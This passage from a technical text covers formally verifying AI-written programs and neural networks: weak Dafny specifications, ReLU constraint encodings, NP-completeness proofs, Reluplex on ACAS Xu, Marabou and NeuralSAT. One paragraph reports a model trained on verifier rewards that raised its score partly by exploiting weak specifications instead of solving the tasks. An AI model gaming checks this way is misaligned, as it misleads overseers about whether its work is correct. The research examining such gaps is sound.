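To see how often AI-written proofs have this kind of problem, the researchers reproduced a pipeline that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025. The pipeline has a model write a program in Dafny, verifies the program and translates it into Python. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to write ten solutions to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions. Only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function in the separate specification.

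The pipeline's instructions to the model plausibly explain this gap, although the researchers didn't rule out other causes. The instructions include an example with no postcondition, only a few sample inputs and expected outputs. Dafny assumes during verification that these outputs are right, and the program checks them only when it runs. Dafny can still prove that the program finishes and never reads past the end of a list, but it has no general statement about the result to prove. At least 355 of the 1,625 verified programs failed an extended set of tests.

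Vempaty and colleagues caution that a proof can be meaningful without referring to the specification, because a programmer may write a useful postcondition such as "result = 2 * x" directly in the program. A postcondition can also refer to a predicate in the specification that is always true, which proves nothing. The 1.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the proofs were meaningful. Stronger evidence is that 94.7% of the verified programs had no postcondition.

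The researchers' own pipeline, which produces Rust programs, requires a reference to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on problems from VeriContest. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

In this pipeline, the model writes the specification. Breen and colleagues instead supplied specifications they had reviewed, then ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the original contest tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications did not limit running time, so the model could use slow methods that were easier to verify. Dafny's translation into Python also slowed the programs down.

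Vempaty and colleagues recommend that developers report at least one check of the specification along with the share of programs that pass the verifier. A check for a reference to the specification takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it would accept the faulty Max program if "result ≥ 0" had a name in the specification.

Post2Exe, which Xie and colleagues developed for VeriContest, is a more thorough check. It turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on deliberately wrong answers. If the postcondition accepts any of them, it is incomplete. Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline produced 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of these (41%) also passed the checks on their specifications. The other programs may well solve their problems, but their proofs don't establish this.

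People miss these gaps too. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. One was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition also accepted −9 and −8. Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions, and it can miss a gap if none of the wrong answers exposes it.

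Weak specifications also cause problems when developers use a verifier to train a model. Tan rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its programs, and the success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the increase came from the model exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the tasks with exploitable specifications and let the model revise its answers using Dafny's feedback, training raised the success rate on the remaining tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%.

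## Writing a neural network and its robustness as constraints

A feed-forward network computes each neuron only once, so its equations are already in single-assignment form. Only the ReLU is awkward to write as a constraint.

The following network, with two inputs and two classes, is small enough to check by hand:

```
z1 = x1 + x2        h1 = max(0, z1)
z2 = x1 − x2        h2 = max(0, z2)
score_A = 2.5
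score_B = h1 + h2
```

At the point (0, 0), B scores 0, so the network outputs A. It is locally robust there at radius ε if it also outputs A whenever x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε.

The equations for z1, z2 and the two scores are linear, so a solver can use them unchanged. A larger network has one such equation for each neuron, with the trained weights as coefficients. Convolutional layers, which image classifiers use to check every part of an image for the same pattern, also compute weighted sums, but they use the same weights many times.

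### Three encodings of a ReLU

The equation h = max(0, z) is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. One way to encode it is as a disjunction, an "or" between the two cases:

(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ h = 0)

Any SMT solver that handles linear real arithmetic accepts this formula. Its SAT solver picks one case for each ReLU, and simplex checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this approach works only for very small networks.

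They instead gave the solver a dedicated predicate, ReLU(z, h), which is true exactly when h = max(0, z). The network then becomes a list of conditions joined only by "and". The SAT solver no longer has to choose a case for every ReLU in advance, but the theory solver needs its own rules for handling the predicate. The theory solver can leave a ReLU undecided and split it into two cases only when necessary.

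The remaining encoding uses a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. It produces a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for such problems already existed because businesses use them for planning and scheduling. Suppose we know that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The ReLU then becomes four inequalities:

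```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
```

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and z cannot be positive. In each case the other upper bound on h has no effect, because z always lies between l and u.

In the small network with ε = 1, both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2. The last two inequalities for h1 are therefore h1 ≤ 2a₁ and h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − a₁), and those for h2 have the same form.

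### Why tight bounds matter

The encoding is correct for any l and u that bound z. When Katz and colleagues tested a mixed-integer solver, they used one very large constant for every neuron. Tighter bounds can make the search much shorter.

First, the bounds l and u on z can show that a neuron is stable: if l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. Neither case needs a 0/1 variable, and removing each variable halves the number of combinations of 0/1 values.

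Second, tight bounds help with the neurons that remain unstable, because they rule out more of the values of h that the network can't produce. A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that it can solve quickly. If this easier problem has no solution, the original has none. But fractional values of a allow values of h that the network can't produce. For example, when z = 0, the network's h is 0, but the easier problem allows h to be as large as 1 if the bounds on z are −2 and 2, and as large as 500 if they are −1,000 and 1,000.

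For the small network at ε = 1, the tight bounds limit B's score to 3 in the easier problem, and the loose ones limit it to 1,001. Neither limit is below A's score of 2.5, so the solver has to split. Setting a₁ = 0 makes h1 zero. With the tight bounds, h2 then can't exceed 2, so B's score stays below A's and this branch is finished. With the loose bounds, h2 can still reach 501, so the solver must also split on a₂. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, finishing branches early can save a lot of work.

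Bounds that are too tight are worse than loose ones because they make the verifier unsound. If someone set u = 1 for both neurons, B's score could never exceed 2, and the solver would report that the network is robust at any radius, even where it is not. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the encoding also requires finite bounds to exist, which is guaranteed only if the specification limits every input, as a local robustness specification always does.

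### The robustness query

To prove that A wins everywhere in the box, the solver looks for a point where it doesn't. For ε = 1, the full query is:

```
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1        −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2        ReLU(z1, h1)
z2 = x1 − x2        ReLU(z2, h2)
h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5
```

The two ReLUs give four cases:

| z1 | z2 | B's score | Upper limit when ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
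| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

B never reaches 2.5, so the query is unsatisfiable and the network is locally robust. For ε = 1.3, the query is satisfiable because at (1.3, 0) both ReLUs output 1.3 and B scores 2.6, which exceeds 2.5. B's highest score in the box is 2ε, so the network is robust for every radius below 1.25, and at 1.25 the two classes tie.

With more than two classes, "A wins" means that A scores higher than every rival. The negation is that at least one rival scores as high as A or higher:

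score_B ≥ score_A ∨ score_C ≥ score_A ∨ …

This gives one alternative for each rival class, so a classifier for the ten digits has nine alternatives, and a classifier with 200 classes has 199. A verifier can check all the alternatives in one query or each in a separate query. It must rule out every alternative to prove robustness, and a point that satisfies any of them is a counterexample.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB files

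Most neural network verifiers read the same two kinds of file. An ONNX file contains the network's layers and weights, and many machine-learning libraries can produce one. A VNN-LIB file contains the conditions on the inputs and outputs. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. For the small network at ε = 1, with A as output 0 and B as output 1, the file would be:

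```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The file describes a counterexample, not the desired behaviour, so "unsat" means that no counterexample exists and the network has the property.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses both formats. Its 2026 report (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*) explains that VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can also express properties that involve several networks.

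When a format can't express a property, researchers sometimes build part of it into the network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a controller keeps an aircraft on a taxiway, and the property compares the controller's output with a linear function of its inputs. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format couldn't express this comparison. The benchmark's network therefore includes extra connections that copy the inputs to the original output layer, followed by a layer that computes the function.

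### Why verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also set out to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets others. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. No one knows of a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

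To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input as the evidence, since anyone can check it by running the network. But they did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange fixed this by instead using a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Once these states are known, every ReLU is linear, so a computer can quickly check whether a suitable input exists by solving a single linear program.

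The other half of the proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three literals each, such as

(p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r)

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so ¬p becomes 1 − p. For each clause, a ReLU computes max(0, 1 − the sum of the three literals). The result is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true:

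```
v1 = max(0, 1 − p − q − r)
v2 = max(0, p + q − r − 1)
y1 = 1 − v1 − v2
```

If every input is 0 or 1, then y1 reaches 1 exactly when both clauses are true.

However, inputs can also be fractions. If they are all 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so y1 is 1 even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs that were supposed to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that every number between 0 and 1 passes this test. They replaced it with one that works. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use an equivalent test:

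x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0

For x between 0 and 1, the left side is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Let y2 be the sum of these distances for p, q and r. The query is then to find inputs between 0 and 1 with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. One solution is p = 1, q = 0, r = 0, which also satisfies the formula.

The same construction works for any 3-SAT formula, and the network is only slightly larger than the formula. A fast, complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

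Checking local robustness is just as hard. Suppose class A has a constant score of 1, class B has the score y1 − y2, and the inputs range over the box of radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2. At the center, A has the higher score because y1 is 1 and y2 is positive. Since y1 is never more than 1 and y2 is never negative, B's score can equal A's only if y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. The network is locally robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange combine the two conditions into one output in much the same way to show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

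VNN-COMP uses networks of this kind to test verifiers for bugs. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses gives c + 2v hidden ReLUs. The organizers know each query's answer in advance, which is rare for neural networks. If a verifier reports that a satisfiable query has no solution, it is unsound.

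### What this means in practice

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that most networks are hard to verify. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers do well on many large formulas.

The number of unstable neurons often matters more than the size of the network. If bounds show that all but 20 of a network's 10,000 ReLUs are stable, a verifier needs to solve at most about a million linear programs. Sälzer and Lange prove more generally that, for any fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem.

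*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines mathematically whether the hard cases depend on exact coincidences, such as weights of precisely 1 and −1, which would not occur in a trained network. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and constant in networks whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. Even then, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every such network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all of NP quickly, which few computer scientists expect.

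The proof starts from a stronger fact about 3-SAT. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. In Soltanalian's networks, this difference becomes a gap between their highest scores that grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows with the number of clauses, but it is nearly always too small to close the gap. With 64 clauses or more, the chance that noise changes the right answer is less than 0.04%.

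This rules out one explanation of why verification might be easy in practice, but the theorem is about networks designed to be hard to verify. As Soltanalian says, it does not show that typical trained networks are also hard.

A counterexample is always easy to check by running the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover exponentially many cases, and no one knows a general way to keep such proofs short.

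### Other activation functions

Some other common operations are also made of linear pieces, so a verifier can encode them exactly. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, is an example, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). Verification is still in NP for networks that use any such functions.

Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities. Albarghouthi gives its formula, which uses exponentials. For local robustness, a verifier can leave softmax out because it never changes which class has the highest score.

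The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is harder to avoid because networks use it between layers. It is curved, so linear constraints can only bound it. For example, if z is between 0 and 1, the output is between 0.5 and 0.74. A proof that uses such bounds is sound, but a counterexample may be false because the real sigmoid might never produce its values. Dividing the range of z into smaller pieces makes the bounds more accurate but creates more cases.

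Binarized networks, by contrast, need little or no arithmetic. Their weights, and often the values passed between layers, are all either 1 or −1, which saves memory and energy on small devices. For example, a neuron might have five inputs, each 1 or −1, and output 1 if their weighted sum is positive. Each product of a weight and an input is then 1 or −1, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least three of the five products are 1. This condition is purely logical, so a SAT solver can handle it without simplex.

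VNN-COMP includes three binarized networks that recognize traffic signs. The one with only binary parameters has about a million of them and identifies 81.5% of German signs correctly. The most accurate network has about 1.8 million parameters, some of which are not binary, and identifies 96.5% correctly.

### The first attempts

Researchers had looked for guarantees about neural networks since the early 2000s, mainly for use in aircraft. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published the first paper on automated verification in 2010. They wanted to prove that a network's output stays within a given range. Their networks used curved activation functions, which they replaced with piecewise linear approximations before passing the problem to an SMT solver. If the solver found a counterexample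 that didn't hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. The largest networks they could handle had about 20 hidden neurons.

Interest in robustness grew after researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013. In 2016 Osbert Bastani and colleagues applied linear programming to classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. They avoided checking many combinations of ReLU states by searching only the region around an input where every ReLU keeps the state it has at that input. The network is linear inside that region, so a single linear program is enough. However, an adversarial example may lie outside the region, so finding none does not prove robustness for the whole box.

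In 2017, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues handled a much larger network, with about 1.25 million parameters. Their method replaces the infinite set of inputs around an image with a finite one and checks it layer by layer. Katz and colleagues object that the guarantee depends on nothing unusual happening between the chosen points.

In the same year, Rüdiger Ehlers combined a SAT solver with linear programming to verify a 1,341-node network that included max pooling. The network was far smaller than Huang's, but the method covers every real-valued input in the region.

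Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake also began using mixed-integer programming in 2017. In the final version of that work, published in 2019 with Kai Xiao, they verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. They used the 0/1 encoding with separate bounds for each neuron. The solver computed rough bounds first and tightened them only for neurons that still seemed unstable. For one MNIST classifier and a perturbation radius of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images in the test set and proved that none existed for the rest.

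## Reluplex and other solvers built for ReLU constraints

An SMT solver that treats each ReLU as an "or" between two cases can handle only very small networks. Until its SAT solver picks a case for a neuron, the constraints that simplex checks don't link the neuron's input z to its output h. Simplex can give z and h unrelated values, so it often finds no contradiction until the SAT solver has picked cases for most of the neurons. In the worst case, the solver must search about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases for a network with 300 ReLUs.

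Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, postpones these choices and often avoids them. Its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex". Simplex lets a variable temporarily violate its bounds, and Reluplex similarly lets h differ from max(0, z).

### The Reluplex rules

Each neuron has separate variables for its input z and its output h. As in ordinary simplex, the solver can directly change only the nonbasic variables. It repeats these steps:

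1. If a variable is out of bounds, repair it with the usual simplex pivots and updates.
2. If every variable is within its bounds but some ReLU is wrong, change one of its two variables, either by setting h to max(0, z) or by setting z to h. If the variable is basic, pivot first to make it nonbasic.
3. If the solver has already worked on the same ReLU five times, split the problem into two branches, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

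The solver stops with a counterexample if all the bounds and ReLU constraints hold. If simplex finds a bound that it can't repair, the current branch has no solution. When every branch ends this way, the query is unsatisfiable.

Repairing a ReLU can push another variable out of bounds, and repairing that variable can break the ReLU again. The limit of five repairs, which Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, stops this cycle from repeating forever. After a split, the ReLU is linear in each branch and needs no more repairs. In the worst case, Reluplex still splits on all n neurons and checks 2ⁿ branches.

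### A worked example

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

```
z1 = x          h1 = max(0, z1)
z2 = −x         h2 = max(0, z2)
y = h1 + h2
```

The query is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. It can, because these equations make y the absolute value of x. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true only when x is not negative.)

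Reluplex doesn't know this and has to search. It first gives each equation an extra variable that must equal 0:

```
e1 = z1 − x
e2 = z2 + x
e3 = y − h1 − h2
```

These three variables start out basic, and every variable starts at 0:

| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e3 is 0.5 |
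| Swap e3 and h1, set e3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 is not max(0, z1) |
| Set z1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e1 is 0.5 |
| Swap e1 and x, set e1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e2 is 0.5 |
| Swap e2 and z2, set e2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The first ReLU breaks in the third row, where h1 is 0.5 but z1 is still 0. Since h1 is now basic and z1 is not, the solver repairs the ReLU by raising z1. The second ReLU never breaks, because z2 only falls and h2 stays at 0. The solver finds the solution x = 0.5, y = 0.5 with three pivots, one ReLU repair and no splits.

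### Avoiding splits when there is no solution

If a query has no solution, the repairs can't succeed, so Reluplex has to rule out every branch. It limits the number of branches by tightening the bounds on its variables during the search.

This reasoning can settle the robustness query from the last section without a split or the table of four cases. B's score was h1 + h2, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and the solver had to find inputs between −1 and 1 for which B scores at least 2.5. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2, so if their sum is at least 2.5, each must be at least 0.5 and both ReLUs are active. B's score is then z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. No inputs can reach the required 2.5, so the network is robust.

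Larger networks usually need some splits, but each split gives the solver new bounds. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

Reluplex also uses backjumping. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, the solver can undo the last three at once. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed, although it regularly checks the rounding error.

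### Networks for collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

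Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, its speed and the drone's own speed. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation has its own network. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

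Engineers had earlier tested collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give dangerous advice between the tested points.

The researchers first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks. Each query was satisfiable and asked whether one output could reach a given value. The limit was four hours:

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
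|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The first four are SMT solvers. Katz and colleagues attribute these solvers' poor results to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and to exact arithmetic, which is slower than floating point. Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, was fast when it didn't need to split the problem into cases and timed out whenever it did.

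The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gurobi because the researchers gave it the loose encoding, not the tighter one that later worked on much larger networks. But it does show that giving a general solver the loose encoding was not enough, even for a network with 300 ReLUs.

### The ten properties

The main experiment checked ten properties that the networks should have. Some apply to most of the networks and others to only one. The times are totals for all the queries that Reluplex settled:

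| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 8 hours |
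| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the drone | 42 proved | 3 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timeout | – |
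| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. A nearby intruder leads to "strong left", even if the last advice was "weak right" | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (tested on a different network from property 6) | proved | 6 hours |

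Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found counterexamples to 36 and timed out on 5. It made about 1.5 million splits for the first property alone, but far fewer than 300 along any one branch.

The short descriptions leave out important conditions. For example, the proof of property 3 covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, nearly head-on courses and speeds of at least 960 feet per second.

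### What the failures meant in the air

Property 2 concerns an intruder more than 10 miles away, flying at no more than 41 miles per hour, while the drone flies at 780 or more. The drone should then have no reason to turn. However, 35 of the 36 networks could give "clear of conflict" the worst score, in which case they would advise a turn.

All 36 networks are for drones that have already received advice to turn. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may get the same advice again even when the intruder is no threat. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The specification was stricter than the experts wanted, which they found out only after the solver had produced counterexamples.

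The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real error. In this property, the intruder is behind the drone and to its right, flying in almost the same direction, and the two aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds. The last advice was a weak left turn. The drone should continue the turn or stop turning, but for some inputs the network advises a right turn or a strong left turn instead. This differs from the original table. Engineers had already seen such a difference in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

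The timeouts left five questions unanswered. Property 7 was especially hard because it covers every direction and heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet, so the solver had few tight bounds to start from.

### Local robustness and the size of the region

The researchers also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five arbitrary inputs and five radii. At three of the inputs, Reluplex proved the network robust even at the largest radius, 0.1. At the other two, it proved robustness at 0.025 and found an adversarial example at 0.05.

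Proofs took much longer for larger regions. For one input, the proof time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025, 22 minutes at 0.05 and 4 hours at 0.1. More neurons can be unstable in a larger box, so the solver has more cases to rule out. Finding an adversarial example was faster, taking between 24 seconds and 4 minutes for the input with a complete set of reported times.

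Five inputs are too few to show how robust the network is in general. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network on slightly different inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer restricts the inputs to a small box. They succeeded only for small networks.

### How fast the same properties are now

The 166 queries that Reluplex settled took about ten days of computing in total. The 2026 competition for neural network verifiers used the same ten properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, each query had a time limit of 116 seconds to keep the whole set within six hours.

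Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, including graphics processors, but the methods are also much better. In a 2023 comparison, described below, the verifier nnenum settled all 186 queries, including the five on which Reluplex timed out, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

Many of these queries are now so easy that they no longer distinguish good verifiers from mediocre ones. One of the 2026 benchmarks therefore makes some of them harder by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons.

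### Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which by default no longer uses the Reluplex repair steps.

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, even if this breaks several others. Marabou's replacement for this procedure, DeepSoI, adds up how far each ReLU's output is from its correct value and tries to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, every ReLU is correct and the solver has found a counterexample. If the solver gets stuck, it splits on the ReLU that seems to have the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently works better than the original repairs.

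Reluplex tightens bounds one equation at a time, while Marabou also calculates bounds across the whole network, layer by layer from the inputs to the outputs. It repeats this calculation after every split, since the new constraint may determine whether other neurons are active or inactive. The next section explains how such bounds work.

Marabou also splits by changing the bounds on existing variables, so it doesn't have to add equations and rebuild the tableau. This more than halved the time spent on simplex. For networks with ten inputs or fewer, Marabou can divide the input region into smaller boxes and check them in parallel. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, but for an image with hundreds of pixels the number of boxes would grow too fast.

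Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries, using one processor core and a one-hour time limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its typical memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These results don't show how Marabou compares with other verifiers.

### NeuralSAT and learned clauses

In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced the verifier NeuralSAT, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue that Reluplex lost most of the benefit of learned clauses. In their view, leaving the ReLUs to the theory solver avoided many splits but gave the SAT solver little to learn from. They make the same criticism of Planet, Ehlers's 2017 verifier.

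NeuralSAT returns to DPLL(T) and gives every neuron a Boolean variable that is true if the neuron is active. A general SMT solver does much the same, but NeuralSAT's theory solver computes bounds for the whole network, including neurons whose state is still undecided, so it can reject a combination of neuron states after guessing only a few of them.

The paper has a small example:

```
z1 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1      h1 = max(0, z1)
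z2 = x1 + x2 − 1               h2 = max(0, z2)
y = −h1 + h2 − 1
```

The property is that y ≤ 0 if x1 is between −1 and 1 and x2 is between −2 and 2. NeuralSAT looks for a counterexample with y > 0:

1. The first bounds allow y to be as high as 1, so the solver has to guess. It guesses that the second neuron is inactive.
2. Then h2 is 0 and y is at most −1, which is a conflict. The solver learns the clause "the second neuron is active" and undoes the guess.
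3. Unit propagation makes the second neuron active, so x1 + x2 is at least 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 can't be negative, and z1 is at least 0.5. The first neuron must therefore be active too. The bound on y is now 0.5, which is still too high.
4. With both neurons active, y = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is another conflict, and there are no guesses left to undo, so the property is proved.

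The solver made one guess and never had to guess the state of the first neuron.

In a larger network, learned clauses usually involve several neurons. For example, a clause might forbid neuron 3 from being active while neuron 8 is inactive. On every later branch where neuron 3 is active, unit propagation makes neuron 8 active without calculating any bounds.

Duong and colleagues point out that in their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause had 16 literals and could rule out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. Though large, this is only one in 65,536 of all the combinations. A clause's value depends on how often the search would otherwise have tried the combinations it rules out.

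### What the comparisons show

NeuralSAT sometimes restarts its search, keeping all the clauses it has learned but making its guesses in a different order. On 60 hard queries about image classifiers, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without them. Duong and colleagues present this as evidence for clause learning and restarts together. But they switched off only the restarts, so the test doesn't measure what the clauses contribute by themselves.

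They also compared NeuralSAT with other verifiers on 683 queries. Three of the others, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, combine bounds with splitting but have no clause learning. These are the numbers of queries that each verifier settled, whether with a proof or a counterexample:

| Verifier | ACAS Xu (186) | Handwritten digits (90) | Larger image classifiers (407) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 78 | 322 |
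| NeuralSAT | 184 | 57 | 306 |
| MN-BaB | 152 | 46 | 285 |
| nnenum | 186 | 52 | 68 |
| Marabou (2021 version) | 184 | 55 | – |
| Marabou (2022 version) | 142 | 47 | – |

Marabou could not handle the larger classifiers. On the small networks, its 2021 version was about as good as NeuralSAT and proved one more of the ACAS Xu properties. NeuralSAT therefore works on much larger networks than Marabou did at the time, but clause learning may not be the reason, because the two tools also calculate bounds differently.

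The best verifier overall, α,β-CROWN, had no clause learning, so a verifier can do very well without it. But its developers had worked on it for over four years and adjusted about ten settings for each set of queries, while NeuralSAT was a prototype that used the same settings throughout.

The next version of the tool, VeriStable, does more to find stable neurons during the search. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, give an example in which a neuron's input initially has bounds of −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming tightens these to 0 and 0.9, so the neuron is always active and the solver never has to split on it. VeriStable also explores several branches in parallel.

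On a set of hard queries, VeriStable solved 12 times as many as NeuralSAT. The paper lists restarts as one of VeriStable's additions, so the version of NeuralSAT it was compared with apparently had none. Part of the gain may therefore come from restarts, as in the earlier test.

In 2024, Marabou's developers were also adding clause learning, but Marabou did not take part in the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT competed, still without special settings for each benchmark. Of the 13 verifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, NeuralSAT is the only one whose developers mention clause learning.

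## Bounding a network's output with interval and linear relaxations

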